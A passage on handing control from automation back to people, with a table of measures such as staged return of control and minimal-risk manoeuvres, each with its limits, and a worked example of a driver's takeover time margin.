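| Staged return of control | Shortens the time needed after the final handover | There is no time for stages, or people are unsure who is in control |
| Displays of state and changes | Shorten the time needed | The automation does not know it is wrong, or shows too much |
| Partial involvement | Shortens the time needed | People take part physically but not in the decisions |
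| Regular manual operation | Shortens the time needed | People practise the wrong skills |
| Minimal-risk manoeuvre | Removes the need for rapid re-entry | The stop is itself dangerous, or the car does not recognise its limit |
| Nuclear grace period | Removes the need for rapid re-entry | Operators intervene wrongly before it ends |

The driver in the earlier example needs 12 seconds to take back control and has 10, a margin of −17%. A display that saves 3 seconds raises the margin to +11%, which is enough for that driver but not for one who is slightly slower. Giving the driver 10 more seconds of warning instead raises it to +67%. If the car can reliably stop somewhere safe by itself, the driver can take even ten minutes to resume control.
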